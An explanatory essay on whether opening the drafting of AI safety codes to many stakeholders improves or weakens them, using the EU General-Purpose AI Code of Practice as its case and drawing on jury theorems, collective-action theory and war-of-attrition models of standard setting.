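# Whether Mass Stakeholder Participation Improves or Dilutes Technical AI Safety Codes

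## What safety codes are and what participation in them means

A safety code is a written set of measures that developers of AI models use to assess and reduce the risks of those models. It specifies which tests to run and when, how much risk is too much, and whom to tell after an accident. Such codes often add detail to a law. The best-known example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which fills in duties that the EU AI Act of 2024 states only in outline. It covers general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots. These models can do many different tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. The company that develops such a model and places it on the market is called its provider.

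The EU opened the drafting of its AI code to about a thousand participants, and people still dispute whether that made the text better or worse. Engineers and regulators had the same dispute earlier over internet protocols, document formats and encryption. The arguments are hard to follow without knowing what legal effect a code has and what participants can do in the drafting.

### Why legislators leave the detail to others

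Legislators who regulate a fast-moving technology risk writing rules so specific that they go out of date before anyone applies them, or so vague that companies are unsure how to comply (Soder and Prović, 2025, *From Code to Compliance*). In the AI Act, legislators mostly chose vagueness. The Act's strictest duties fall on providers of models with systemic risk, a term for large-scale risks that come from the capabilities of the most powerful models. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out these duties in four short points. Providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the model secure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that it is unclear what the second duty means in practice.

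The Act does include one numerical threshold, which shows why legislators avoid them. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The code's drafters expected its safety chapter to bind 5 to 15 providers at any time, but by July 2025 about 33 models already exceeded the threshold, according to Soder and Prović. One provider can have several models, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Still, the Commission, the EU's executive, may have to change the threshold, which it can do without a new law.

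The EU usually supplies technical detail through harmonised standards. Legislators set essential requirements, and regulators and industry turn these into technical specifications. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, calls this co-regulation. The Commission requests a standard, and a standards body writes it, usually by consensus among the interested parties. A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that it has met the law on the points the standard covers.

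This method is slow. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late. The duties on general-purpose models were due to start in August 2025, before any standard for them would be ready, so providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears.

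A code gives signatories less legal protection than a standard would. The 2026 regulation describes codes as having "limited legal effect" and expressly rules out a presumption of conformity, although some commentators, including CSET, wrote that signing the EU code brings one. A signatory has a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the regulator can still disagree.

Company policies are weaker still. OpenAI and Anthropic had written their own safety frameworks before the EU code existed, and the code asks for something similar, with additions such as risk thresholds that the provider must set in advance. But a company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, without having to satisfy any authority. The EU code is backed by the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent providers of general-purpose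 AI (GPAI) its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

### How Article 56 divides the work

*Article 56* of the Act sets out the procedure for making a code. The AI Office "may invite" all providers, along with national authorities, to participate in drawing up a code. Civil society organisations, academics, independent experts and downstream providers (firms that build on someone else's model) "may support the process". The article therefore gives providers a more central role than everyone else, but gives nobody a right to participate. The Act's preamble gives the reason for consulting outsiders. According to the European Commission's *Recital 116*, codes should reflect the state of the art and take a diverse set of perspectives into account. These aims are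 separate, since a group made up only of excellent engineers might achieve the first but not the second.

Who writes the text? The article leaves that open. In practice the AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to do it.

The Commission then assesses whether the code covers the Act's duties, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and publishes its assessment. This is approval only in a loose sense. Under the original Act, the Commission could also approve a code by a formal legal act that gave it general validity across the EU. The EU abolished that power in 2026, reasoning that instruments with so little legal effect did not need formal approval. Participants have no vote at any stage. If the code had not been finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office had found it inadequate, the Commission could have imposed its own common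 rules, and everyone involved knew this.

Signing is voluntary. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised signatories streamlined compliance. Providers that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that they meet them. If a provider later breaks the law, the Commission may take its commitments under a code into account when setting the fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, a legal commentary from the drafting period, says this could lead to leniency, but warns that signatories who break their commitments might face higher fines.

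A code that no provider signs does little good, so the drafters need the consent of the firms they are writing rules for, however many other people they invite to take part.

### Five ways of taking part

Forms of "participation" differ in how much influence they give people. In a consultation, the weakest form, an authority chooses the questions, often before any text exists, and people answer them. People who comment on a draft have more influence because they can object to specific wording. Those who attend meetings can also hear the drafters' reasons and perhaps challenge them, though speaking time is scarce. In the EU code's working groups, ten preselected people could speak at each meeting, according to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. Voters can pass or block a text. Drafters write and change it, and they decide which comments to act on.

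This ranking is only approximate, because a company whose staff meet the drafters in private may have more influence than a voter who can only accept or reject the finished text.

An invented example shows how much the result of participation depends on how it is arranged. Suppose a draft code requires an outside team to test every new model for ten working days before release, and 1,000 people take part in the consultation. Seven hundred of them work for providers or their business partners and want the requirement deleted. The other 300 want to keep it. One of those 300, a test engineer, has also noticed that the draft does not specify which version of the model the team receives, so a provider could hand over one version and release another.

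The same thousand people, with the same opinions, can produce different codes depending on whether they vote or comment. If they vote, they reject the requirement 700 to 300, and the engineer's discovery is lost. If they comment and thirteen drafters decide, the drafters can keep the requirement and add the words "in the version to be released".

The thirteen drafters could also have ignored all thousand comments, or listened only to the seven hundred. The voters and the drafters are open to different kinds of pressure. Someone who wants to control the vote needs 501 people, and so has reason to bring in allies. If the drafters decide by majority, winning over seven of them is enough, which makes private lobbying attractive.

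A description of participation therefore needs to cover the participants' makeup, meaning the interests and kinds of expertise they bring, as well as their number. If university researchers who favour testing replaced three hundred of the company employees, the vote would flip even though the total stayed the same.

### What would count as better or worse

**Rigour** is how specific, checkable, technically sound and complete a code's requirements are. A useful test is whether two inspectors working independently would reach the same verdict on the same company. Commitment 8 of the EU code, which covers who inside a provider manages systemic risk, meets this test in some places but not others. Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance) and requires the provider to describe in its safety framework how it has allocated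 them, which an inspector can check. Measure 8.3 requires providers to promote a healthy risk culture, and two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a provider has done so.

Yet the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the commitment, focuses on the more concrete measure, Measure 8.1, which names four roles that are evidently harder to apply than to list. The report came out more than a year after the code and supplies a detailed checklist for this measure, where clarification was most needed.

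Readers can judge a code's completeness by looking for what is missing. MediaLaws notes that the final code has none of the key performance indicators that *Article 56* calls for "as appropriate", and that the Commission accepted their absence for the time being. Soder and Prović point out that the code requires state-of-the-art safety mitigations without specifying which ones. Technical soundness is harder to judge from the text, since a code can precisely prescribe a test that measures the wrong thing.

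Dilution is a change that makes a requirement vaguer, narrower, optional or harder to check, such as adding "where appropriate" to the ten-day test. The term applies whether or not the drafters had a good reason for the change. The Verfassungsblog contributor argued in April 2025 that the third draft of the EU code demanded more than the Act allows. On that view, some cuts would be legal corrections, even if they left the public with less protection.

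**Timeliness** depends on which deadline is used. The Act required a code by 2 May 2025. It came out on 10 July, about ten weeks late, but three weeks before the duties began to apply and more than a year before the AI Office could enforce them. The technology also changes quickly, and a code published on time can still describe tests for the previous generation of models. Timeliness therefore also depends on how soon the text needs revision and whether anyone revises it.

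**Capture** means steering rules towards the interests of those they are meant to bind and against the public interest. Observers can check who had access to the drafters and whose requests appeared in the next version. In the EU case, MediaLaws objected that providers had dedicated workshops with the drafters to which civil society groups and academics were not invited. This is evidence of unequal access, but it does not prove capture, since providers know their own models best and a change they request can be a good idea. The evidence of capture is stronger when firms asked for a change, others gave reasons against it, and the drafters made the change without answering those reasons.

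A captured code can also be strict. Companies already established in the market can benefit from expensive requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

### Two opposed claims

One argument for including many participants is that they know more than a small group. A code on systemic risk touches software security, biology, law and corporate management, and thirteen people will not know all of it. More readers also find more mistakes, and outsiders who follow the drafts make it harder for incumbents to soften a requirement unnoticed. Soder and Prović add that some of the questions, such as what should count as a systemic risk, are not technical. They cite polling in which 82% of US voters said that technology executives cannot regulate themselves, though this measures whom people trust, not who writes good codes. They also concede that stakeholders can be included for show and then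 ignored.

Sceptics answer that reading every comment takes time, which under a fixed deadline leaves less time for writing. Participants also want incompatible things. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, providers tend to prefer assessing themselves, while civil society groups press for mandatory outside audits. The quickest way to settle such a dispute is to write a sentence that each side can interpret as it likes. MediaLaws argues that the EU's tight schedule favoured large organisations with staff to spare and penalised people who could not spend whole working days reviewing drafts. An open process could therefore end up with much the same makeup as a closed one. MediaLaws concludes that participants should have had more time and a share in the writing, but a sceptic could conclude instead that the EU should abandon open participation and appoint a small, balanced committee.

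Both sides can be right about the same code, because reviewers may catch a serious error in one draft and then bargain the next into vague wording. The two sides disagree mainly about which effect is larger and how much that depends on who takes part and who holds drafting power.

### Why one case cannot settle it

The actual code can't be compared with one written by thirteen experts behind closed doors in 2025, or one passed by a thousand voters, because neither exists. This makes even the ten-week delay hard to interpret. A closed group might have finished in March, or it might have produced a code that no provider would sign and had to start again. It is also hard to tell whether a company's complaint caused a requirement to be dropped, since the drafters may already have had legal or technical doubts about it.

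Controversial subjects attract more participants, but they also take longer and produce more compromise wording, whoever does the writing. Large processes would therefore tend to look slow and vague even if the extra people had no effect, so comparing them with small ones does not isolate the effect of participation. Small processes can also look better for reasons unrelated to their size. For example, a company that writes its own framework can finish quickly because it chooses what to promise.

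One of the better comparisons follows a single code from draft to draft, which at least holds the subject constant. Another is between standards one organisation produced with outside review and those it produced without. Both leave other explanations possible, but those explanations become less likely if the same pattern appears in encryption, document formats and AI, under different laws and in different decades.

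## What theory predicts when more people join a drafting committee

Three lines of theory bear on how extra participants affect a code. They address how well groups judge, who makes the effort to join them, and how long they take to agree. Mathematicians and economists developed these theories before general-purpose AI models existed, so nobody fitted the predictions to the EU's experience.

### Pooled judgement

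The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, made the classic argument for large groups in 1785. His jury theorem applies to a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters err independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Under those assumptions, a bigger group is more often right, and a big enough group is almost always right.

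Suppose a committee votes on whether a proposed test would detect a dangerous capability in a model, and each voter independently gets such questions right 60% of the time. A majority vote among three people gives the right answer if all three are right (0.6³, or 21.6%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%), which adds up to about 65%. With 101 voters, the figure is about 98%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among 101 is right about 2% of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

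Condorcet's jury theorem implies that adding participants makes a safety code's technical content sounder, as long as each participant is more likely to be right than wrong on the questions and forms their views independently.

In practice, voters rarely form their judgments separately. Even a secret ballot doesn't make them independent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), because they have often read the same evidence and learned the same methods. If the main published study of a test is misleading, everyone who relied on it makes the same mistake. Even an enormous group would be right only about 80% of the time if the shared evidence pointed the wrong way in one dispute out of five. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem that allows for shared causes of error, and concluded that large crowds are fallible but still better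 than small groups.

Even occasional copying can make a large group much less accurate. If the 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, but the other hundred copy one prominent member a quarter of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time, roughly as often as a majority of three independent voters. When the prominent member is right, the majority almost always is too. When that member is wrong, each of the others has only a 45% chance of being right, and the majority is right in about 13% of cases.

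Adding members with less expertise can also make a committee's majority less reliable. Three specialists who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority in about 90% of cases. If two newcomers who are right 55% of the time join them, the figure falls to 85%. Adding more such newcomers can eventually make up for this, but it takes about 120 in total to get back to 90%. Admitting only specialists would avoid the problem, but organisers don't know people's error rates, and credentials can be a poor guide to them.

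People who share what they know in discussion usually become better judges, but they can also pass on their mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some bodies are too large to deliberate well.

All of this concerns voting, whereas participants in the EU process could only comment. When people comment, one person who spots a flaw can be enough, like the test engineer in the earlier example. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of noticing a particular mistake, there is a 12% chance that at least one of thirteen readers will notice it, and near certainty that at least one of a thousand will. So the case for including more people is stronger when they comment than when they vote, provided the drafters have time to find the useful comments.

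Pooling judgments can't settle a question that has no correct answer. Whether a test detects a capability is a factual question, but how much risk the public should accept depends partly on values and interests, so a majority view on acceptable risk mainly reflects who was on the committee.

### Who takes the trouble to attend

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why the people who take part are seldom a fair sample of those affected. When a group wins a favourable rule, all its members benefit, even those who did nothing to obtain it. In a large group, where each member has little at stake, everyone has reason to leave the work to others, whereas a single member of a small group may have enough at stake to do it alone.

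Opening the drafting meetings to everyone does not change who would gain from sending a specialist to them. In the invented example of the ten-day testing requirement, deleting the requirement would save each of ten providers €2 million, or €20 million in total. It would cost each of 10 million members of the public €5 in added risk, or €50 million in total. Sending a specialist costs €100,000, which is worthwhile for a provider if it raises the chance of deletion by more than five percentage points. No member of the public would find it worthwhile, even one who could save the requirement single-handedly, because each has only €5 at stake.

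The economist George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulators in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors. They succeed because they have concentrated stakes and can offer politicians votes and money, while the people who bear the costs are scattered and poorly informed. Together, Stigler's and Olson's arguments imply that an open drafting process will favour incumbents unless something offsets their advantage in organisation.

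*Governing the Anti-commons* (Simcoe, 2013) draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who documented many communities that set up their own rules for sharing fisheries and irrigation water. Her cases are evidence against any claim that people can't organise without outside help. But those communities are local and depend directly on the resource, whereas the people an AI accident might harm are mostly strangers with no particular reason to think about it. Advocacy groups with charitable funding are probably a better counterexample for safety codes, since a donor can pay for a specialist whom no individual citizen would send.

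Attendance can also be lopsided for reasons unrelated to group size. *Meetings with costly participation* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner, 2000) models a meeting that anyone may attend, where attending is a burden and the outcome is a compromise between the attendees' positions. In the model, few people attend and moderates stay away, because someone who likes the probable compromise gains little by going. Osborne's *Understanding Participatory Democracy* gives the example of a school meeting about homework. Five parents want none and five want three hours a day, so the median is an hour and a half. If one more parent who wants none attends, the median falls to zero. People at the extremes therefore have a strong reason to attend, and the result can change if one of them is ill that evening.

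Something like this happened in Rhode Island, where sport fishers wanted conservation and commercial fishers wanted larger catches. Osborne and colleagues describe two successive public hearings, with a different side in the majority at each, after which policy shifted first towards conservation and then towards extraction. More systematic evidence comes from the clam fishery off the US Mid-Atlantic coast. In *Meetings with Costly Participation: An Empirical Analysis*, Turner and Weninger (2005) found that firms with extreme preferences were much more likely to attend regulatory meetings, as were larger, closer and more influential firms.

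Olson's argument predicts that many providers will attend but few people will speak for the public. The meeting model predicts that both providers and committed safety campaigners will attend, while those in between stay away, such as a hospital that uses an AI product and would accept most versions of the code. On either view, reducing the burden of attending should improve balance more than sending out more invitations. Ancient Athens eventually reduced that burden by paying citizens about a day's wage to attend the assembly.

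### Waiting for the other side to give in

A consensus rule lets each important camp hold up agreement. Economists model the result as a war of attrition, a contest that harms both sides the longer it lasts and ends when one of them concedes.

In the dispute between supporters of self-assessment and supporters of outside audits, for example, the side that gets its way receives a benefit a, the other receives a smaller benefit b, and each loses c for every month they disagree. Both sides know these figures, and both prefer either version to having no code. Neither can sensibly plan to concede after, say, six months, because it would do better to concede today and avoid the losses from waiting. Unless one side gives in immediately, either may concede at any moment, and neither can predict when the other will.

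Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, shows how to find the rate at which they concede. Each side must be indifferent between giving up now and waiting slightly longer. Waiting costs c a month. It brings a gain of a − b if the other side concedes, which happens at some monthly rate λ. The two balance when λ(a − b) = c, so λ = c/(a − b). A concession by either side ends the dispute, so disputes end at twice that rate, and the average delay is

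(a − b) / (2c).

With a = 10, b = 6 and c = 1, the average delay is 4/2, or two months. If the losing side would receive only 2 instead of 6, the average rises to 8/2, or four months, and about one dispute in seven lasts longer than eight months.

In the formula, delay depends on how much better it is to win than to lose and on how much each side loses by waiting, not on how many people are on each side. A thousand participants who care little which version prevails could agree quickly, while two companies with rival products could argue for years. Simcoe (2010) notes in *Standard Setting Committees* that a few coalitions often do the bargaining in a large committee. The study links slower internet standards to growing commercial conflict.

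Headcount can still matter indirectly. If newcomers have more to lose than the existing members, they widen the gap between a and b. Newcomers may also bring their own proposals. In *The Generalized War of Attrition*, Klemperer and Bulow (1999) examined a contest in which every firm suffers until the group chooses a standard, and found that when a firm gives up doesn't depend on how many rivals it has. The contest may still last longer when there are more proposals, because the last two contenders are then likely to be unusually determined. Extra supporters for an existing proposal would not have this effect.

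In the formula, delay grows as c shrinks. A provider that is comfortable without a code is therefore a difficult opponent, because a side that loses nothing by waiting has no reason to concede. In a version Levin considers, each player might be of a type that never quits, and the side in the weaker position sometimes concedes at the start. Deadlines after which legal duties apply with or without a code, like the one in the AI Act, give providers that want to use the code to show compliance more to lose by waiting.

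Real negotiators can also compromise on the text. In Simcoe's model, the sides can offer concessions, and delay becomes excessive only when they disagree about who gains and conceding leaves a side worse off. Compromise can save time but make the text less rigorous. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) describes how negotiators ended a deadlock over a modem standard by including both competing protocols. A safety code could end the dispute over audits in the same way, by allowing "self-assessment or an outside audit". When a deadline rules out further delay, conflict is therefore likely to produce options and vague wording.

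### When a neutral party should step in

In the simple model, the fight is pure waste. Each side could get b by conceding on the first day, and because it is indifferent between conceding and fighting, its expected payoff from fighting is also b. With a = 10 and b = 6, each side expects 6. Settling the matter by coin toss on the first day would give each side 8 on average.

Farrell and Simcoe's version of the model, unlike a coin toss, takes into account which proposal is better. Each sponsor knows the quality of its own proposal but not its rival's. Everyone gains more from a better standard, but the winner's share of the benefit, W, is larger than the loser's, L. A sponsor with a weak proposal gives up early, because the other proposal is probably better and the sponsor will share in the benefit. A sponsor with a strong proposal holds out. The better proposal therefore wins, but it takes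 a delay to find out which one it is.

The delay grows with vested interest, defined as v = (W − L)/L, where W is the winner's share and L is the loser's. If the shares are 10 and 6, v is two-thirds. If they are 10 and 2, v is 4, and a sponsor with a proposal of the same quality holds out six times as long. The longest delays occur when both proposals are good, which is also when choosing the wrong one does the least harm.

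This gives a useful role to a neutral party who can't judge the proposals and can only stop the contest and pick at random. At any moment, the sponsor about to give up has a proposal of quality q, and the proposals still in contention have a higher average quality, G. The neutral party should keep waiting as long as G is greater than (1 + v)q.

If quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 and vested interest, v, is two-thirds, the neutral party should wait until sponsors of all proposals below about 43 would have conceded. The coin then decides roughly a third of disputes. When v is 4, the cut-off falls to about 11 and the coin decides nearly four-fifths. Strong vested interests make screening so slow that it is better to accept more mistakes and finish sooner. When vested interest is weak and proposals differ greatly in quality, it can be best never to intervene.

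Farrell and Simcoe suggest that a neutral committee member with the deciding vote could play this role, as could a government agency that will make the choice itself if the industry hasn't agreed by a set date. The Commission was in a similar position to that agency, because it could impose common rules if the EU code failed. The EU code's independent chairs had more power than the neutral party in the model, since they could evaluate and rewrite proposals.

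A tie-breaker with expertise should be more useful, but expertise doesn't make a tie-breaker harder to influence. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) warn that governments that intervene in technical standards may lack knowledge, be subject to regulatory capture, or lock everyone into the version they support.

The model also implies that more meetings, a popular remedy for delay, won't help much if participants are waiting for each other to give in rather than working through technical problems. Starting before companies have invested in rival approaches should help more, although people know less at that stage about which approach is best.

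However, willingness to wait is an imperfect signal of quality. A large company may hold out because delay does it little harm, while a small one that urgently needs a standard gives in even though its proposal is better. The model also measures success by the benefits to participants. If everyone in the room profits from a lax rule, they will agree to it at once, even though it harms people outside the room.

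### Predictions for the cases

The cases can test the following predictions:

- Outside reviewers should improve a text most on technical points that someone can check, and least on how much risk to accept. Reviewers with different training should find more errors than a larger number with the same training.
- An open invitation should attract large companies and committed campaigners, and few small firms or moderate users, unless someone pays for their time.
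- Where incumbents dominate attendance, requirements that are expensive for all of them should weaken or disappear. Requirements that mainly burden smaller rivals should survive.
- Delay should rise with the stakes that divide the participants. A small committee of commercial rivals should take longer than a large one with little money at stake.
- Under consensus rules and a firm deadline, the most contested clauses should end up optional or vague. Without a deadline they should be late, or never appear.
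- A process in which a neutral party can end disputes should finish sooner than a pure consensus process with similar conflicts, and lobbying should concentrate on that party.
- Companies that write their own rules should finish fastest, and should leave out the commitments that would cost them most.

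## Who took part in drafting the EU code for general-purpose AI

The AI Office originally planned to draft the EU code in private, according to Martin Ebers, the legal scholar who criticised the third draft on Verfassungsblog. After critics objected, the office consulted nearly 1,000 stakeholders, which Ebers calls "the opposite extreme". The Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 did not change.

### From the call for participants to the final text

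The office invited applications on 30 July 2024 and ran a public consultation that closed in September. On 30 September nearly 1,000 participants joined an online opening meeting, according to the European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission called the whole body of participants the plenary and divided it into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern every provider of a general-purpose model. The other three dealt only with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should govern it.

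Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs ran the groups and had the power to draft the code. Four worked on transparency and copyright, and nine on systemic risk. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests in the outcome, and tried to balance gender and geography. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists their names in its opening statement. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, chaired the group on technical measures, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance.

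The figure of a thousand participants includes officials from the member states and observers from other countries. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted just under 400 approved organisations, so some of the thousand presumably worked for the same organisations and others took part as individual experts.

In each drafting round, the chairs published a draft, participants commented through an online survey and in working group meetings, and the chairs met providers separately before rewriting the text. The timetable was tight. In the second round, the draft came out on 19 December 2024 and the working groups met from 13 to 17 January, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Written comments were due on Wednesday 15 January, so participants could not include anything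 they learned at Thursday's meeting on governance or Friday's on copyright.

| Stage | Opened | Comments due | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | 30 July 2024 | September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | about 10 days later | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 158 general forms and 107 on risk assessment |

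The chairs published the first three totals. The counts for the third draft are approximate and come from a request by the researcher Mateus Carvalho through AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents. Adding the counts for the two kinds of form would probably count some respondents twice, because the same request lists 229 general forms and 150 on risk assessment for the second draft, more than the official total of 336. The number of each kind of form fell by about 30% between the second draft and the third. Participants had 19 days to comment on the third draft instead of 27, and some may have given up or decided that little would change so late.

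The final text came out on 10 July 2025, 69 days after the legal deadline. About 22 of those days came from the third draft, which the Commission had promised for the week of 17 February but published on 11 March. The other 47 were added after that draft, when participants spent 19 days commenting on it and the chairs then worked for another 102 days without publishing a new one.

Most of the delay therefore arose when the thousand participants had little left to do. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the participants' comments slowed the drafters down, although the drafters did have a last batch to work through. They were also under outside pressure. In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the code, as Cynthia Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* for Euronews. The chairs also needed a text that large companies would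 sign. The AI Board and the Commission approved the code in the last days before the duties took effect on 2 August, according to *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part.

### What an ordinary participant could do

The Commission said that participants in working group meetings could give spoken feedback, question the chairs and answer polls. But participants said in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* that they had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool that lets an audience vote for questions. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, though some participants said that it occasionally avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments during the meeting, but they could respond to speakers with emojis.

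The two descriptions are compatible, since a few preselected people did speak. Applicants sometimes had to request a speaking slot before they had received the document under discussion.

Letting participants vote on questions brings some of the weaknesses of majority voting into a process meant to rest on comments. The test engineer in the earlier example, who noticed that a draft did not specify which version of a model to test, would have needed votes from enough strangers for the chairs to hear the point at a meeting. A question that many people already had in mind would have had a much better chance. An organised group could also push its own questions to the top if its members knew each other, but many did not. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but never received one, so she wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked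 them up afterwards.

The written survey suited the engineer better, because a comment there needed no votes, but the chairs may not have had time to consider it properly. Comments on the first draft closed around 24 November and the second draft came out 25 days later, so the chairs had to handle 354 submissions, about fourteen a day including weekends, while also rewriting the code. They said in the third draft that feedback had led to "substantial changes", but a participant whose comment had no visible effect could not tell whether the chairs had rejected it or overlooked it.

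Participants needed staff to follow the drafting, and civil society organisations often had one or two people covering the entire code, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. An anonymous source at an AI governance non-profit told the Observatory that large technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined. Nobody appears to have counted, and the source may have exaggerated, but the comparison fits Olson's prediction about who can afford to send a specialist.

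### The providers' workshops

Providers had all the same channels as other participants, and the Commission also invited them, as the code's "main addressees", to separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs in each drafting round. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared, so providers could influence that draft as well as later revisions. The fourth round of workshops was in the week of 24 March 2025.

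Civil society organisations had long asked for their own workshop and got one on 24 March, six days before the final comments were due. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) records that the chairs had announced extra sessions for these organisations and for downstream firms when releasing the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression organisation, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the chairs warned at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

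There were decent reasons to meet providers separately, since they know their own models best and the code needed their signatures. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a compromise in which the AI Office included civil society groups, though the Act did not require it to, and gave providers direct access in return. Protecting trade secrets is a less convincing reason, since anything disclosed in a workshop for some thirty competing companies would reach competitors anyway.

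None of these reasons required the AI Office to withhold what the companies said from other participants. In December 2024 the Commission promised to share the minutes of the provider workshops with the whole plenary, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it never did. Minutes of some kind did exist, because Carvalho's request, a year later, lists five sets of workshop minutes among the documents he wanted. If participants had seen what providers asked for, they could have responded in the next survey, with almost no extra work for the chairs.

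### The claim that companies weakened the code

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, published a joint investigation at the end of April 2025. They interviewed people involved in the process and obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft lobbied member states. They reported that fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those invited to the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations had no access to these meetings.

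Their most telling evidence is that Google and Microsoft used identical language to ask the drafters to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk for providers to consider, and the third draft made it optional. Several copyright measures also became softer. The second draft called for providers to carry out copyright due diligence on datasets they obtained from others, whereas the third called for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them.

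The investigators could not show that the companies' requests caused these changes, and Ebers thought that even the softened copyright measures went further than the Act allowed. The investigators also focused on cases where the companies succeeded, although the third draft still required outside assessment, which technology firms had opposed since the first draft.

Corporate Europe Observatory exists to expose corporate influence, and many of its sources were anonymous, so its account needs checking against others. The Commission's own documents confirm the group's central point about access. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part "through the same channels". The second statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's web page, which describes the provider workshops as an addition to the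 plenary.

A more serious accusation concerns the months after the last public comments. In a 30 June opinion piece, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end. If so, those companies could influence a text that most other participants couldn't see or defend. The legal article *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) mentions the same concern, but only as an allegation.

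Meta had a place in the provider workshops but refused to sign the code, while 24 other providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed by the time *Regulating AI Agents* appeared. Meta's refusal may mean that the drafters resisted its demands, but its threat not to sign might still have won concessions, and it could then have refused anyway without losing anything.

### The complaint about the consultants

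The AI Office hired three outside organisations to help run the process: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. According to people who dealt with them, they organised meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised the written comments. They did not write the code. With hundreds of submissions, drafters who are short of time may rely on the summaries, so an objection missing from a summary could be dropped without anyone having decided to reject it.

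All three had commercial ties to companies the code would cover. Microsoft gave Wavestone a partner award in 2024 and had chosen it to help French companies adopt the Copilot assistant. Intellera had become part of Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI services and works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The think tank's corporate members, which pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Google, Meta, Apple, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft. Corporate Europe Observatory did not report any case in which a consultant distorted or withheld a comment.

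Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring. He thought the ties might still be a political problem and wanted to know whether the consultants had declared them. Wavestone cited its customers' privacy when the investigators asked about its tasks, and the other two did not reply.

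In early June 2025 the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates bad administration by EU institutions. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports that the complaint focused on the two consultancies. The groups argued that EU rules oblige the Commission to reject a contractor with a vested commercial interest. The Ombudsman had already warned about similar contracts in 2020.

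The outcome of the complaint is unclear. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* discusses several conflict-of-interest cases in its section on integrity, but not this one. The AI inquiry it describes concerns the EU's standards bodies and came from a separate complaint. Without a decision or the contractors' declarations, outsiders can establish that the ties existed but not whether they affected the code.

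### The claim that companies had too little say

Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". In *AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, a post on its Disruptive Competition Project blog, the technology trade association CCIA had already calculated that developers made up only 4% of participants, even though they understood the technology best and would have to apply the code.

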